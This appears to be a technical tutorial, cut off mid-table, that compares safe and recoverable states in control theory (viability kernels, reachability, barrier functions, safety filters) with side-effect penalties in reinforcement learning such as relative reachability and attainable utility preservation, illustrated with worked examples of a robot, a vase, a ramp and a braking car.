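# Recoverable states in control theory and in reinforcement-learning impact measures

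## What it can mean for a state to be recoverable

A state is recoverable, loosely, if a machine in that state can still get back to an acceptable one. Researchers in two fields have defined this idea exactly. In control theory, the study of how to steer physical systems such as aircraft and robots, a state is safe if some course of action from it avoids failure for ever. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a numerical reward which actions to take, researchers have proposed impact measures, which penalise the agent for reducing what it can still reach or achieve. The two definitions share much of their mathematics but can lead to different conclusions about ordinary cases.

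A wheeled robot has to cross a room to its charging dock. A vase stands on the straight line to the dock, and along one wall a ramp drops to an open stairwell. The ramp is too steep and smooth for the robot to brake on it or climb back up. If the robot takes the straight line and breaks the vase, it can still run errands indefinitely without falling down the stairs, but it can never return the room to a state in which the vase is whole. If it steers round the vase but swings too wide and rolls onto the top of the ramp, nothing has broken and the robot has not yet fallen, but it will fall whichever way it turns its wheels.

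"Recoverable" can mean that the robot can still avoid disaster, or that it can still restore what was there before. Beside the broken vase, the robot can avoid disaster but cannot restore the room, while on the ramp it can do neither.

The ramp is a small example of what *Human-AI Safety* (2024) treats as the basic difficulty of safety-critical control: an action that seems to violate no constraint now can still lead to a state from which catastrophe is unavoidable. According to *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025), control researchers therefore distinguish the set of states in which failure has already happened (the robot in the stairwell) from the set in which an irrecoverable mistake has made failure inevitable (the robot on the ramp).

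### The robot as a Markov decision process

Reinforcement-learning researchers usually describe a case like this as a Markov decision process (MDP). *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues at DeepMind, 2018) writes an MDP as a list of five items, (S, A, r, p, γ).

S is the set of states. A state must include everything that affects what happens next, so for the robot it includes the square it stands on and whether the vase is whole. If the robot moves fast, the state must also include its speed. A robot that can brake at 1 m/s² needs 12.5 centimetres to stop from half a metre per second, and more than a metre to stop from 1.5 metres per second, so whether it can recover from a spot near the ramp can depend on its speed. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026) show this effect for a small simulated car on a race track in *Unified Overview of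 Safety Certificate Functions*, a tutorial on methods for proving that a system stays safe. The car's state consists of its position (two numbers), heading, speed and turn rate. The region from which the car can stay on the track shrinks inward from the edges as its speed rises.

A is the set of actions, here moving one square in any direction or staying put. The transition function p(s′|s, a) gives the probability that the next state is s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. Control theorists call this function the dynamics and often write it without probabilities, as x′ = f(x, u), where x is the state and u is the control. On the ramp, every action leads to the next square down. The dynamics also include what other people do. If the owner of the room replaced broken vases every Monday, p would include this, and breaking a vase would become reversible.

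The reward r(s, a) is the number the agent receives for an action. Let it be 1 for the move that arrives at the dock and 0 for every other move. A policy π(a|s) is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With these the value function of a policy is the total discounted reward that an agent can expect when it starts in s and follows π:

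V^π(s) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ], with s₀ = s.

The Q-function, Q^π(s, a), is the same expected total when the agent first takes action a and follows π only afterwards. For the best policy it obeys a recursion:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′|s, a) max Q(s′, a′),

where the sum runs over next states s′ and the maximum over next actions a′.

Suppose γ is 0.9, the straight route takes four moves with the vase in the second square, and the detour takes six. At the start, the Q-value is 0.9³, or 0.729, for going forward and 0.9⁵, or about 0.590, for stepping aside. An agent that picks the action with the higher Q-value drives through the vase to save two moves. A designer who had thought of the vase could prevent this with a penalty of 0.2 for breaking it, which lowers the Q-value of going forward to 0.549.

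The no-op, the action of doing nothing for one time step, has a special role in impact measures. Krakovna and colleagues assume that such an action exists and that it has the same effect as switching the agent off for that step. The designer can then compare what happened with an imagined sequence in which the robot only takes the no-op. If a draught would have knocked the vase over anyway, the vase also falls in the imagined sequence, and the designer can avoid counting the breakage against the robot. However, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) point out in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* that an agent can influence its environment merely by being present, as a robot parked in a doorway does. The no-op also doesn't keep the robot in place on the ramp, because with its motors off it slides down another square.

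### Two senses of reachability

Both fields use the word "reachability", but in ways that are easy to confuse. A control theorist usually starts from a set of states and works backwards. The tutorial *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) defines the backward reachable set of a target as the states from which a system can arrive in the target at the end of a given period. A backward reachable tube covers arrival at any moment within the period, which is the relevant notion when the target is a hazard such as a stairwell. In the tutorial's example of two aircraft, the target consists of all configurations in which they are already closer than the five miles that American regulators require, and the backward reachable set consists of those that could lead to a collision despite the best possible control.

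The same construction works for targets that a designer wants the system to reach. *Forward Trajectory Steering for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2026) describes the tube in an avoid problem as the states from which the system will inevitably fail. In a reach problem, the tube contains the states from which a system that acts optimally will reach its goal whatever the disturbances. Control theorists also combine the two problems by computing a reach-avoid set, which contains the states from which the system can reach a target without entering the failure set on the way.

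In impact measures, reachability is a relation between two single states. Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of y from x as

R(x; y) = max E[ γᵣ^N ],

where N is the number of steps the agent takes to get from x to y, the maximum runs over policies, and γᵣ is a discount factor of its own, which may equal 1. This is again a value function, for an agent whose only reward is 1 for reaching y. Since y is a complete state, "at the dock with the vase whole" and "at the dock with the vase broken" are two different destinations. With γᵣ at 0.9 the robot at its starting point has a reachability of 0.9⁶, about 0.53, for the dock with a whole vase and 0.9⁴, about 0.66, for the dock with a broken one. Once it has broken the vase, its reachability for every state with a whole vase is 0. If γᵣ is 1, the number of steps no longer matters and R is simply the highest probability with which the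 agent can ever get to y.

The two senses can conflict for the same robot position. When the robot is at rest on level ground a metre from the ramp, the bottom of the stairwell is reachable in the impact-measure sense because the robot can drive over the edge. In the control sense, the robot is outside the stairwell's backward reachable tube because it can stay where it is.

They also treat chance differently. Bansal and colleagues model disturbances as an opponent who sees each control input and responds to it at once. They do this because the guarantee has to hold even under the worst possible gust for the chosen control, not because they think the wind reacts to the pilot. R takes an expectation instead. Suppose the robot stands on a waxed patch where it has a one per cent chance of skidding onto the ramp, whether it tries to leave or stays for another step. A worst-case analysis puts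 the patch among the doomed states, while undiscounted reachability of the dock falls only from 1 to 0.99. Control theory has probabilistic versions of safety too, so this difference is more of habit than of principle, but it affects what each field's results guarantee.

### Where the two ideas come from

Viability theory dates from 1976. Jean-Pierre Aubin and other mathematicians developed it for systems that have to stay within limits, in biology and economics as well as engineering. Its basic problem is to find the viability kernel, which is the set of all states from which at least one policy avoids the failure set forever. Reachability analysis finds such a set by first computing its complement. As Ganai, Gao and Herbert (2024) explain in their survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning*, one computes the states from which the system may end in failure whatever policy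 it follows, and the safe set is everything else. The Hamilton-Jacobi version is named after the type of partial differential equation it solves, and engineers have applied it to the automatic landing and aerial refuelling of aircraft.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) presents side effects as one of five practical research problems, though the problem had already come up in informal discussions of "low impact agents". In the paper's example, a robot has to move a box across a room and knocks over a vase of water in its path. A designer can penalise breaking the vase, but nobody can list everything else a robot might damage, from electrical sockets to walls. The paper suggests penalising change to the environment in general, but notes that a penalty on distance from the initial state would give the robot a reason to prevent all change, including changes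 made by other people. Later researchers proposed more careful penalties, including relative reachability, based on the average loss in the reachability of states, and attainable utility preservation (AUP), based on changes in how well the agent could pursue a set of other rewards.

The purpose of such a penalty was not obvious. In *Low impact versus low side effects*, Stuart Armstrong (2017) imagined that the surface of Venus warms by one degree while an AI system works on a cure for cancer. People who want to avoid harmful side effects should gladly accept a warmer Venus in exchange for a cure, but people who want the system to have little impact should be alarmed, because only an immensely powerful system could have warmed Venus at all. A penalty that gives every state equal weight reflects neither judgement.

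Amodei and colleagues also raise the control theorist's question in the 2016 paper, under the separate heading of safe exploration. They discuss agents that try out actions while they learn and may trap themselves in states they cannot leave. They propose, among other things, letting an agent explore freely wherever even its worst action is recoverable. In their example, an aircraft may dive towards the ground as long as it can pull out in time.

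### What each field takes for granted

Control theorists usually assume that they know the dynamics. Of the seven methods that Wang and colleagues compare, five need a model and the other two learn from data. All seven start from a specified failure set. If the robot's designer includes only the stairwell in that set, the guarantee covers the stairwell but not the vase. Adding "vase broken" would protect the vase, but Amodei and colleagues thought that such a list could not be finished. Wang and colleagues concede that in changing environments no one can fully specify the constraints in advance.

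Impact measures do not need the failure set, but in their original form they need a list of states, because the penalty averages over all of them. Krakovna and colleagues tested theirs on small grid worlds with tabular Q-learning, which stores one Q-value for every pair of state and action. A room of 100 squares has 200 states if it contains one vase, which can be whole or broken, and about 105 million if it contains twenty. The number of cells grows in a similar way in classical reachability analysis, which divides each dimension of the state into a grid. At 100 points per dimension, the five numbers that describe the race car give ten billion cells. Ganai and colleagues report that engineers have used such grids for systems of at most six dimensions.

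Many impact measures also assume that the no-op is harmless. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent driving a car on a highway, which will probably crash if it does nothing. Amodei and colleagues had earlier described the same problem with a robot that suddenly stops acting while carrying a heavy box. The assumption is reasonable for a cleaning robot on a level floor. Lindner and colleagues regard choosing a safe comparison as an open problem in tasks that need continuous control.

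A robot that senses its surroundings only through a camera has no formula for the dynamics and no list of states. One of the robot-arm systems that Wang and colleagues review takes in 128-by-128-pixel colour images, each made up of 49,152 numbers. No one can lay a grid over a space that large or average over its states one by one, so any judgement about what the robot can still avoid or restore has to come from something it has learned.

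## Safe sets in control theory

Suppose the designer has a formula for the dynamics, a list of states and a failure set, all of which the camera-guided robot lacks. If the system is small enough, a computer can work out exactly which states are safe.

### The viability kernel

Let K be the set of states outside the failure set. The viability kernel is the set of states in K from which at least one policy keeps the system in K forever. *Viability Theory* (Aubin, Bayen and Saint-Pierre, 2011) shows a starting point in the kernel from which one trajectory leaves K and another stays in it.

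When time moves in steps, with s′ = f(s, a), a computer can find the kernel by elimination. It starts with K₀ = K and in each round removes the states from which no action leads to a state still in the set:

Kₙ₊₁ = { s in Kₙ : f(s, a) is in Kₙ for at least one action a }.

The procedure stops when a round removes nothing. Suppose the ramp in the robot's room is three squares long. The first round removes the bottom square, because every action there leads into the stairwell. The second round removes the middle square, because every action there leads to the bottom square, and the third removes the top square for the same reason. The fourth removes nothing, because the robot can stay put on any level square.

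The surviving set is the kernel. A state removed in round n leads to failure within n steps whatever the agent does, so it can't belong to the kernel. A state that survives has an action leading to another surviving state, so the agent can stay in the surviving set forever. If the number of states is finite, the rounds must end. In the robust version, a state survives a round only if it has an action that leads into the surviving set under every possible disturbance.

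In the chapter *Viability and Capturability*, Aubin (2011) credits the algorithm to Patrick Saint-Pierre and compares it with the more obvious method of simulating many trajectories from each state. A simulation covers only finitely many steps, so it cannot show that a trajectory stays in K for ever. Elimination determines whether such a trajectory exists, without computing any trajectories.

The same computation shows which actions are safe. Aubin defines a regulation map that gives, for each state in the kernel, the set of actions whose next state is also in the kernel. An agent that always picks from this set stays safe. Aubin also proves that the set cannot be larger, since every other action leads out of the kernel.

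Elimination is harder in continuous time. Frankowska and Quincampoix (1990) point out in *Viability Kernels of Differential Inclusions with Constraints* that elimination generally fails if each step simply removes the boundary points of K where every available velocity points outwards and then closes the set again. If K is a solid region, closing the set puts the removed boundary back, so the region never shrinks. They instead remove a ball around each such point, small enough that every trajectory starting in it must leave K. They prove that the remaining sets converge to the viability kernel, assuming, among other things, that speeds are bounded and that the available velocities change gradually from one state to the next.

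A designer also has to take care when replacing continuous time with discrete steps. Aubin gives the example of the growth law dx/dt = rx(1 − x), under which x stays between 0 and 1 if it starts there. The similar discrete rule xₙ₊₁ = rxₙ(1 − xₙ) with r = 5 takes x from 0.5 to 1.25 in a single step. The viability kernel of the interval [0, 1] under this rule is a Cantor set, which has infinitely many points but contains no interval.

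### From a set to a number

The kernel separates safe states from those from which failure is unavoidable, but it doesn't show how close a safe state is to the kernel's boundary. Control theorists therefore often compute a safety value function V(s). They start from a margin function l(s), which is negative inside the failure set and nonnegative outside it. V(s) is the smallest margin the agent will ever meet, starting from s, if it acts to keep that minimum as large as possible.

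The smallest margin from now on is either the present one or the smallest one met later, whichever is lower. The agent can't change the present margin, but its next action affects the later ones. This gives the equation

V(s) = min{ l(s), max over a of V(f(s, a)) }.

If V(s) ≥ 0, the margin never becomes negative under the best policy, so the system never enters the failure set. If V(s) < 0, the system enters the failure set at some point even under the best policy. The states with V(s) ≥ 0 are therefore exactly the viability kernel.

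To compute V, one starts with V₀ = l and repeatedly applies the right-hand side of the equation. For the robot, let the margin be −1 in the stairwell, then 1, 2 and 3 on the ramp squares from bottom to top, and 4 on the level square beside the ramp.

| Square | V₀ = l | V₁ | V₂ | V₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level, beside the ramp | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Top of the ramp | 3 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| Middle of the ramp | 2 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
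| Bottom of the ramp | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Stairwell | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The values of the ramp squares turn negative in the order in which elimination removed the squares. In general, Kₙ is the set of states with Vₙ ≥ 0. The top of the ramp starts with a margin of 3 and ends with a value of −1, because the robot will end up in the stairwell.

The computation starts from l because the equation has more than one solution in this example. A function equal to −1 everywhere also satisfies it, but would classify the whole room as unsafe. Starting from l and working downwards gives the largest solution, which is the correct one. Researchers who learn V from data usually use a discounted version of the equation, which has only one solution.

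V also provides a recovery policy, in which the agent always takes the action with the highest V(f(s, a)). The equation implies that V(s) is never greater than this maximum, so V cannot fall while the agent follows the policy, and an agent that starts in a state where V is at least zero remains in such states.

Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin (2005), in *A Time-Dependent Hamilton–Jacobi Formulation of Reachable Sets for Continuous Dynamic Games*, proved a continuous-time counterpart for a system that faces an adversary. Their value function solves a partial differential equation and is at or below zero at the states from which the adversary can force the system into a hazardous target within a given time. If the game were scored only at its final moment, a trajectory that entered the target and left again would count as safe. They prevented this by allowing the adversary to freeze the motion at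 any time. In the discrete equation, taking the minimum with l(s) has the same effect, because a later high margin can't make up for an earlier low one.

Mitchell and colleagues also explain why they prefer to compute a number for each state rather than a set. Some older methods computed the shortest time to reach the hazard, which has the same value at every safe state. A controller needs more information in safe states that could become unsafe without the right input.

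### A car in front of a wall

For a braking car, one can work out V by hand. The car is at distance d from a wall and drives towards it at speed v. Its greatest deceleration is a_max. The state is the pair (d, v), and the car fails if it hits the wall. Under full braking it stops after v/a_max seconds and covers v²/(2a_max) metres on the way. The state is therefore recoverable if

v²/(2a_max) ≤ d.

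At 10 m/s, with a maximum braking rate of 5 m/s², the car needs two seconds and 10 metres to stop. If it is 12 metres from the wall, it can stop with 2 metres to spare. If it is 9 metres away, it can no longer avoid a collision. Even if the driver brakes fully at once, the car will hit the wall about 1.4 seconds later at roughly 3.2 m/s. If it were travelling at 9 m/s, it could still stop from the same spot, since it would need only 8.1 metres.

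If the margin is simply the distance to the wall, the safety value function is

V(d, v) = d − v²/(2a_max),

which is the distance left when the car comes to rest. It is 2 for the car at 12 metres and −1 for the car at 9 metres.

### Control barrier functions

A car could respect this limit by driving at full speed until it is 10 metres from the wall and then braking as hard as it can. Control barrier functions make it brake earlier and more gently.

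Let h be a function that is non-negative on a safe set and negative outside it. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, trace the idea to the 1940s, when the mathematician Nagumo showed that a system stays in such a set if and only if h is not decreasing at the boundary, where h = 0. Some later methods required that h never decrease anywhere, which is stricter than necessary. For the car, take h = d − v²/(2a_max) and let u be its acceleration, negative when it brakes. Then

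dh/dt = −v − vu/a_max.

If h is never allowed to decrease, u must be at or below −a_max whenever the car is moving, so even a car one kilometre from the wall would have to brake as hard as it can.

The modern condition is that h may fall no faster than αh, where α is a positive constant:

dh/dt ≥ −αh.

The car may use up its spare distance quickly while it has plenty, but ever more slowly as it runs out. If the condition always holds, h(t) is at least h(0)e^(−αt), so it never drops below zero. A function h is a control barrier function if, in every state considered, at least one available control satisfies the condition. (Ames and colleagues allow any strictly increasing function of h that is zero at zero in place of αh.)

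For the moving car, the condition becomes

u ≤ a_max(αh/v − 1).

With α = 1 per second and a speed of 10 m/s, the limits are as follows.

| Distance to the wall | h | Highest permitted acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 20 m | 5 m/s² |
| 20 m | 10 m | 0 |
| 12 m | 2 m | −4 m/s² |
| 10 m | 0 | −5 m/s² |
| 9 m | −1 m | −5.5 m/s², more than the brakes can deliver |

At 12 metres the car must already use four-fifths of its braking power. A larger α lets it brake later. With α = 5 per second, it could still hold its speed at 12 metres.

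Ames and colleagues state two main theorems for systems whose rate of change depends linearly on the control. If h is a control barrier function and its gradient does not vanish on the boundary, any sufficiently smooth controller that satisfies the condition keeps the system in the safe set. The condition is also necessary for closed and bounded sets of this kind, because if some controller can keep the system inside such a set, then h is a control barrier function on that set.

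The first theorem also implies that if noise or a modelling error pushes the system slightly outside the set, the controller will bring it back. This helps only where a suitable control also exists outside the set. The car has no such control at 9 metres, because it would need better brakes.

The plain distance d would be a poor choice of h for the car, because its rate of change is −v, which does not contain the acceleration. If v becomes too large to satisfy the condition, the driver cannot reduce it instantly. Ames and colleagues deal with such cases by also constraining how fast the rate of change may vary. Another solution is to include the speed in h, for example by using the stopping distance.

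They also give a general way to construct h. The designer chooses an evasive manoeuvre, such as hard braking or swerving, and sets h to the smallest margin that would occur if the system started the manoeuvre now. With full braking, this gives the formula above. With gentle braking at 2.5 m/s², the car would need 20 metres to stop, so h would be −8 at a distance of 12 metres. The resulting safe set leaves out many states from which the car could stop in time, but it includes none from which a collision is unavoidable. The designer has to simulate only one manoeuvre instead of searching over all policies.

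### Safety filters

A safety filter is a mechanism that checks each action proposed by the controller in charge of the task and replaces it if it would take the system out of the safe set. With a control barrier function, the filter chooses the permitted control closest to the proposed one:

minimise (u − u_task)² subject to dh/dt ≥ −αh.

If the task controller commands the car at 12 metres to accelerate at 1 m/s², the filter makes it brake at 4 m/s² instead. If the task controller commands braking at 4.5 m/s², the filter changes nothing. The filter doesn't depend on how the task controller works, so a designer can use it with a human driver or a neural network.

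A filter can also use V directly, allowing any action whose next state has a value of at least zero and otherwise switching to the recovery policy. This restricts the task controller as little as possible but may intervene abruptly, like the driver who waits until 10 metres.

Other filters rely on a backup policy, such as the evasive manoeuvre above, to keep a way out available. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) reviews three such designs and compares the sets of states in which each filter stays inactive. The comparison matters because a filter built around gentle braking, for example, would take over from the driver well before there was any need.

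Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in *The Safety Filter*, review the wider family of safety filters and propose a single framework for comparing and combining the different types. They see a trade-off between traditional methods, which rely on a model and struggle with large or unfamiliar problems, and data-driven methods, which tend to lack well-understood guarantees.

Engineers have used barrier functions on real machines. Ames and colleagues describe an experiment in which a small wheeled robot stays in its lane and keeps a minimum time gap behind another robot. They also simulate a two-legged robot walking across stepping stones, where missing a foothold by a few centimetres would cause a fall. *Human-AI Safety* proposes extending filters to conversation. In its hypothetical example, an AI system revises its advice to specify a microwave-safe bowl before giving it.

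### Reaching a target without failing

A system often has to reach a target as well as stay safe. A robot that never leaves its starting square avoids the stairwell but never charges its battery. For such tasks, the relevant set is the reach-avoid set, which Aubin calls the capture basin. It contains the states from which the system can reach its target in finite time without failing on the way.

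The computation runs in the opposite direction to elimination. It starts with the target states and in each round adds every non-failure state with an action that leads into the set so far. When nothing more can be added, the set is complete. If g(s) is a second margin, non-negative inside the target and negative outside it, the corresponding equation is

W(s) = min{ l(s), max{ g(s), max over a of W(f(s, a)) } }.

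Here the iteration starts from W₀ = min{l, g} and moves upwards. A state has a value of at least zero if it is not a failure state and is either already in the target or one action away from another state whose value is at least zero.

Neither the kernel nor the reach-avoid set always contains the other. A robot locked in a side room can stay safe indefinitely but cannot reach a dock in the hall. If the car's target is a line painted 5 metres before the wall, the car at 9 metres belongs to the reach-avoid set because it reaches the line without hitting anything, even though it cannot avoid crashing afterwards. To exclude such cases, the designer has to choose a target in which the system can remain safely, for example by requiring the car to be at rest there.

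Margellos and Lygeros (2009), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Reach-Avoid Differential Games*, extended the continuous-time theory to the combined problem of reaching a target while avoiding unsafe states, with nonlinear dynamics and an opponent. They wrote that earlier methods either worked only for linear systems or could have numerical problems because of discontinuities.

### What the proofs assume

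All these guarantees rest on four assumptions, and the car at 12 metres shows how little error each of them can tolerate.

The safe set is only reliable if the dynamics used to compute it are correct. If the road is wet and the brakes can only decelerate the car at 4 m/s², the car needs 12.5 metres to stop. The formula still gives a spare distance of 2 metres, but the car can no longer stop in time.

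The controller must also observe the state. If the speedometer reads 10 m/s when the true speed is 11, the stopping distance is 12.1 metres and the car will hit the wall.

The failure set must include every state to be avoided, as the vase example showed. If it includes only hitting the wall, a car that stops 2 metres short, as the theorem guarantees, will still crush a bicycle parked 3 metres from the wall.

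Finally, disturbances must stay within a known bound. A designer who assumes that a slope reduces braking by at most 1 m/s² will require 12.5 metres for stopping from 10 m/s. If the slope actually reduces braking by 2 m/s², the car needs almost 17 metres.

A designer can guard against uncertainty in the dynamics by treating an uncertain quantity as a disturbance. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this may be too pessimistic for quantities that are constant or change slowly. Their method lets the adversary vary an unknown parameter from moment to moment, so a car whose weight is unknown but fixed would be modeled as if its weight could keep changing to the worst possible value. This makes the safe set smaller than it needs to be.

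Mitchell and colleagues' theorem concerns the exact solution of their equation, but their program approximates that solution on a grid. The program was accurate when they tested it on a three-dimensional aircraft problem with a known solution. However, they acknowledged that some algorithms from viability theory could guarantee on which side of the true boundary their errors would fall, and that no such guarantee yet existed for their own type of method.

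### The cost of exact computation

A grid with 100 points in each of six dimensions has 100⁶, or 10¹², cells. Storing one four-byte number per cell takes four terabytes, and each round of the computation must compare the available actions in every cell. A drone's state has twelve dimensions (three each for position, orientation, velocity and rates of rotation), so a grid of the same resolution would have 10²⁴ cells.

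In 2005 Mitchell and colleagues could work interactively with up to three dimensions, and found four or five slow but feasible. Aubin says the tables become very large at about the same number of dimensions. The regulation map takes even more space because it needs entries for combinations of states and actions. Mitchell and colleagues thought that methods that follow trajectories forwards, instead of filling a grid, might scale better, but some of those they reviewed could not handle an adversary and others required linear dynamics.

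Hardware has improved since then, and *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (2026) presents a solver that runs in real time on a graphics processor carried by the robot. But the number of grid cells still grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. At 100 points per dimension, handling a thousand times as many cells adds only one and a half dimensions.

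## Penalties for lost reachability and changed attainable utility

An impact measure does without a failure set. The designer keeps the task reward and subtracts an amount that grows as the agent moves the world away from a reference state, called the baseline. In the form that Krakovna and colleagues use, an agent that takes action a in state s receives

r(s, a) − β d(s′; b),

where s′ is the next state, b is the baseline state, d measures how far s′ deviates from b, and β is a weight. The designer can choose b and d separately. Lindner and colleagues count the weight as a third choice and consider all three difficult in practice.

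### A penalty instead of a ban

Krakovna and colleagues think that forbidding actions, as a safety filter does, works well when the designer knows exactly what the agent must avoid, but is too rigid as a general rule against side effects. For example, making an omelette requires breaking eggs, which is irreversible. A rule against making the starting state unreachable would therefore forbid the omelette, even if someone wanted it.

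With a penalty, the agent can weigh the damage against the reward. Suppose the penalty for breaking an egg or a vase is 0.2. An agent that receives a reward of 1 for an omelette and nothing otherwise will break the egg. The robot on its way to the dock will go round the vase, because breaking it would save two moves, which are worth only about 0.14 at the start.

The disadvantage is that a large enough task reward can outweigh any amount of damage. Naiff and Goel's review *Low-impact agency* (2023) describes the obvious way to set the weight, which is to start so high that the agent does nothing, then lower it until the agent completes the task. This works only if there is a range of weights at which the agent is both useful and safe. The designers must also notice when they have left that range, which is hard if the agent can foresee long-term effects that they can't. *An Approach to Hinton's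 Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) returns to a strict order of priorities, in which a constraint on harm comes first and an objective is used only to choose among the options that satisfy it.

### Relative reachability

State reachability R(x; y), which measures how surely and how soon an agent in x can get to y, obeys a recursion much like the one for Q-values:

R(y; y) = 1, and R(x; y) = γᵣ max over a of Σ p(z|x, a) R(z; y) if x ≠ y.

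A penalty based on R counts delays as well as permanent losses if the discount factor γᵣ is below 1. When γᵣ is 1, an action that the agent can reliably undo incurs no penalty. Krakovna and colleagues prove that the discounted version approaches the undiscounted one as γᵣ approaches 1.

The simplest deviation measure is unreachability:

d(s; b) = 1 − R(s; b).

Suppose the baseline is the room as the robot found it. If the robot has rolled three squares away and γᵣ is 0.9, the penalty is 1 − 0.9³, or 0.271. Without discounting, the penalty is zero, because the robot can roll back. Once the robot has broken a vase, the penalty is 1 and cannot rise further, so the robot has no reason to spare a second vase.

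Krakovna and colleagues therefore proposed relative reachability, which compares what the agent can reach from the present state with what it could reach from the baseline:

d(s; b) = (1/|S|) Σ max{ R(b; x) − R(s; x), 0 }.

The sum runs over all states x, and |S| is the number of states. Only states that have become harder to reach add to the penalty.

They work through a world with two vases and an agent that can break either. The world has four states, and the agent can reach all of them while both vases are whole. If it has broken vase 1, it can reach only the present state and the one with both vases broken. It has lost two of the four states, so the undiscounted penalty is 0.5. If it then breaks vase 2, it has lost three and the penalty is 0.75. The unreachability penalty would be 1 in both cases. With discounting, the penalty for breaking the first vase is (1 + γᵣ)/4, which is 0.475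 when γᵣ is 0.9.

The increases shrink quickly, however. In a world with a hundred vases, the first breakage removes half of the reachable states, and each later one removes half of the remainder. Ten broken vases bring the penalty to 0.999, and the other ninety together add less than 0.001. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving each state its own weight, perhaps learned from human feedback, since people care about reaching some states much more than others.

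Counting the reachable states would miss some side effects. Suppose the agent has broken vase 1, whereas in the baseline vase 2 is broken instead. The agent can reach two states in either case, so the count is the same, but relative reachability gives a penalty of 0.25 because the agent can no longer reach the state in which only vase 2 is broken. Krakovna and colleagues make the same objection to penalising a loss of empowerment, which measures how much control an agent has over its future state.

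In a large world, an agent may be unable to return to exactly the same state x even if it can get very close. A variant of the reachability measure therefore gives partial credit for similar states. If δ is the distance between x and the state the agent reaches, the credit is e^(−δ), which is 1 for a perfect match and falls towards 0 as the distance grows. This variant requires someone to supply a sensible distance measure.

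### Attainable utility preservation

In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) start from the possibility that the task reward is wrong. Designers who notice a mistake can correct the reward, but this helps little if the agent has already wrecked a factory's equipment. The agent should therefore preserve its ability to pursue the correct reward, even though it doesn't yet know what that is.

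Their proposal, AUP, gives the agent a set of auxiliary rewards R₁, …, Rₙ and penalises it for changing how well it could pursue them. The correct reward need not be among them. The authors expect that an action that damages one goal will usually damage many others, as spilled paint interferes with every task that requires a clean floor. If Qᵢ is the Q-function for the auxiliary reward Rᵢ, the penalty is

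Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, no-op)|,

and the agent receives

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ Penalty(s, a)/Scale(s), with Scale(s) = Σ Qᵢ(s, no-op).

Suppose the robot has made its first move and stands directly in front of the vase. One auxiliary reward gives it 1 for returning to its starting square with the vase whole, and another gives it 1 for reaching the dock, whether or not the vase is broken. The starting square is one move away and the dock is three. With a discount factor of 0.9, the Q-values are as follows.

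| Action | Q for returning, vase whole | Q for the dock | Penalty | Penalty/Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-op | 0.900 | 0.729 | 0 | 0 |
| Step aside | 0.810 | 0.656 | 0.163 | 0.10 |
| Drive through the vase | 0 | 0.810 | 0.981 | 0.60 |

Stepping aside is penalized because it puts both destinations one move further away. With Turner and colleagues' default discount factor of 0.996, the scaled penalty falls to 0.004 for stepping aside but is still about 0.50 for driving through the vase.

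The scaling term keeps the penalty from depending on arbitrary units. If the designer multiplies all the auxiliary rewards by ten, the penalty and the scale both grow tenfold and their ratio stays the same. Alternatively, the designer can divide by the penalty for some mild action. *Towards a New Impact Measure*, the blog post that introduced AUP, divides by the penalty for making one paperclip. This version also stays the same if the designer adds a constant to every auxiliary reward.

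According to Turner and colleagues, the weight λ roughly expresses how likely the designer thinks the task reward is to be wrong. If reaching the goal ends the episode and earns a reward of 1, the agent can pursue no auxiliary reward afterward, so the penalty for finishing equals the scale and the agent receives 1 − λ. When λ is greater than 1, the agent therefore does better by never finishing.

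The agent can learn the auxiliary Q-values by ordinary Q-learning while it learns the task. Turner and colleagues prove that its estimates converge when there are finitely many states and actions, given standard assumptions about exploration and learning rates. The basic penalty needs no model of the dynamics, because Qᵢ(s, a) and Qᵢ(s, no-op) are both entries in the agent's learned Q-table.

### One family of measures

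Krakovna and colleagues show that both penalties are instances of a more general formula:

d(s; b) = Σ wₓ f( Vₓ(b) − Vₓ(s) ).

Here x ranges over a set of goals, Vₓ(s) is how well the agent can do at goal x from state s, wₓ is a weight, and f determines which differences count.

| Measure | Goals x | Vₓ(s) | Weight wₓ | f(z) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative reachability | Every state | R(s; x) | 1/number of states | max{z, 0} |
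| AUP | Auxiliary rewards | Highest expected total reward | 1/number of rewards | \|z\| |

Turner and colleagues write their penalty with Q-values rather than state values, and use a scaling term instead of the equal weights in the table.

To turn AUP into relative reachability, the designer uses one auxiliary reward for each state, worth 1 in that state and 0 everywhere else, and counts only decreases. The designer must also let the agent collect each auxiliary reward only once per episode. If the agent could stay in state x and collect 1 at every step, the value of x would be 10 at a discount factor of 0.9, whereas R(x; x) is always 1. Turner and colleagues approximated relative reachability in their experiments by capping these values at 1.

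AUP can require much less computation than exact relative reachability, which compares every pair of states: 40,000 pairs in a room with 200 states and about 10¹⁶ in the room with twenty vases. AUP needs only one Q-function for each auxiliary reward. Turner and colleagues speculate that an agent could first learn to handle vases, clean floors and operate equipment, then use those Q-functions as its auxiliary set in a more ambitious job. The designer would then not need to list the states or the possible kinds of damage.

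### Three baselines

Suppose the robot breaks the vase on its second step and reaches the dock on its fourth. During the third step, the room's owner eats a sandwich. A designer who wants to judge the robot's impact after four steps could compare the room with any of the following states.

| Baseline | How to obtain it | Sandwich | Vase | Robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Record the state at the start | Uneaten | Whole | At the start |
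| Inaction | Take four no-ops from the start | Eaten | Whole | At the start |
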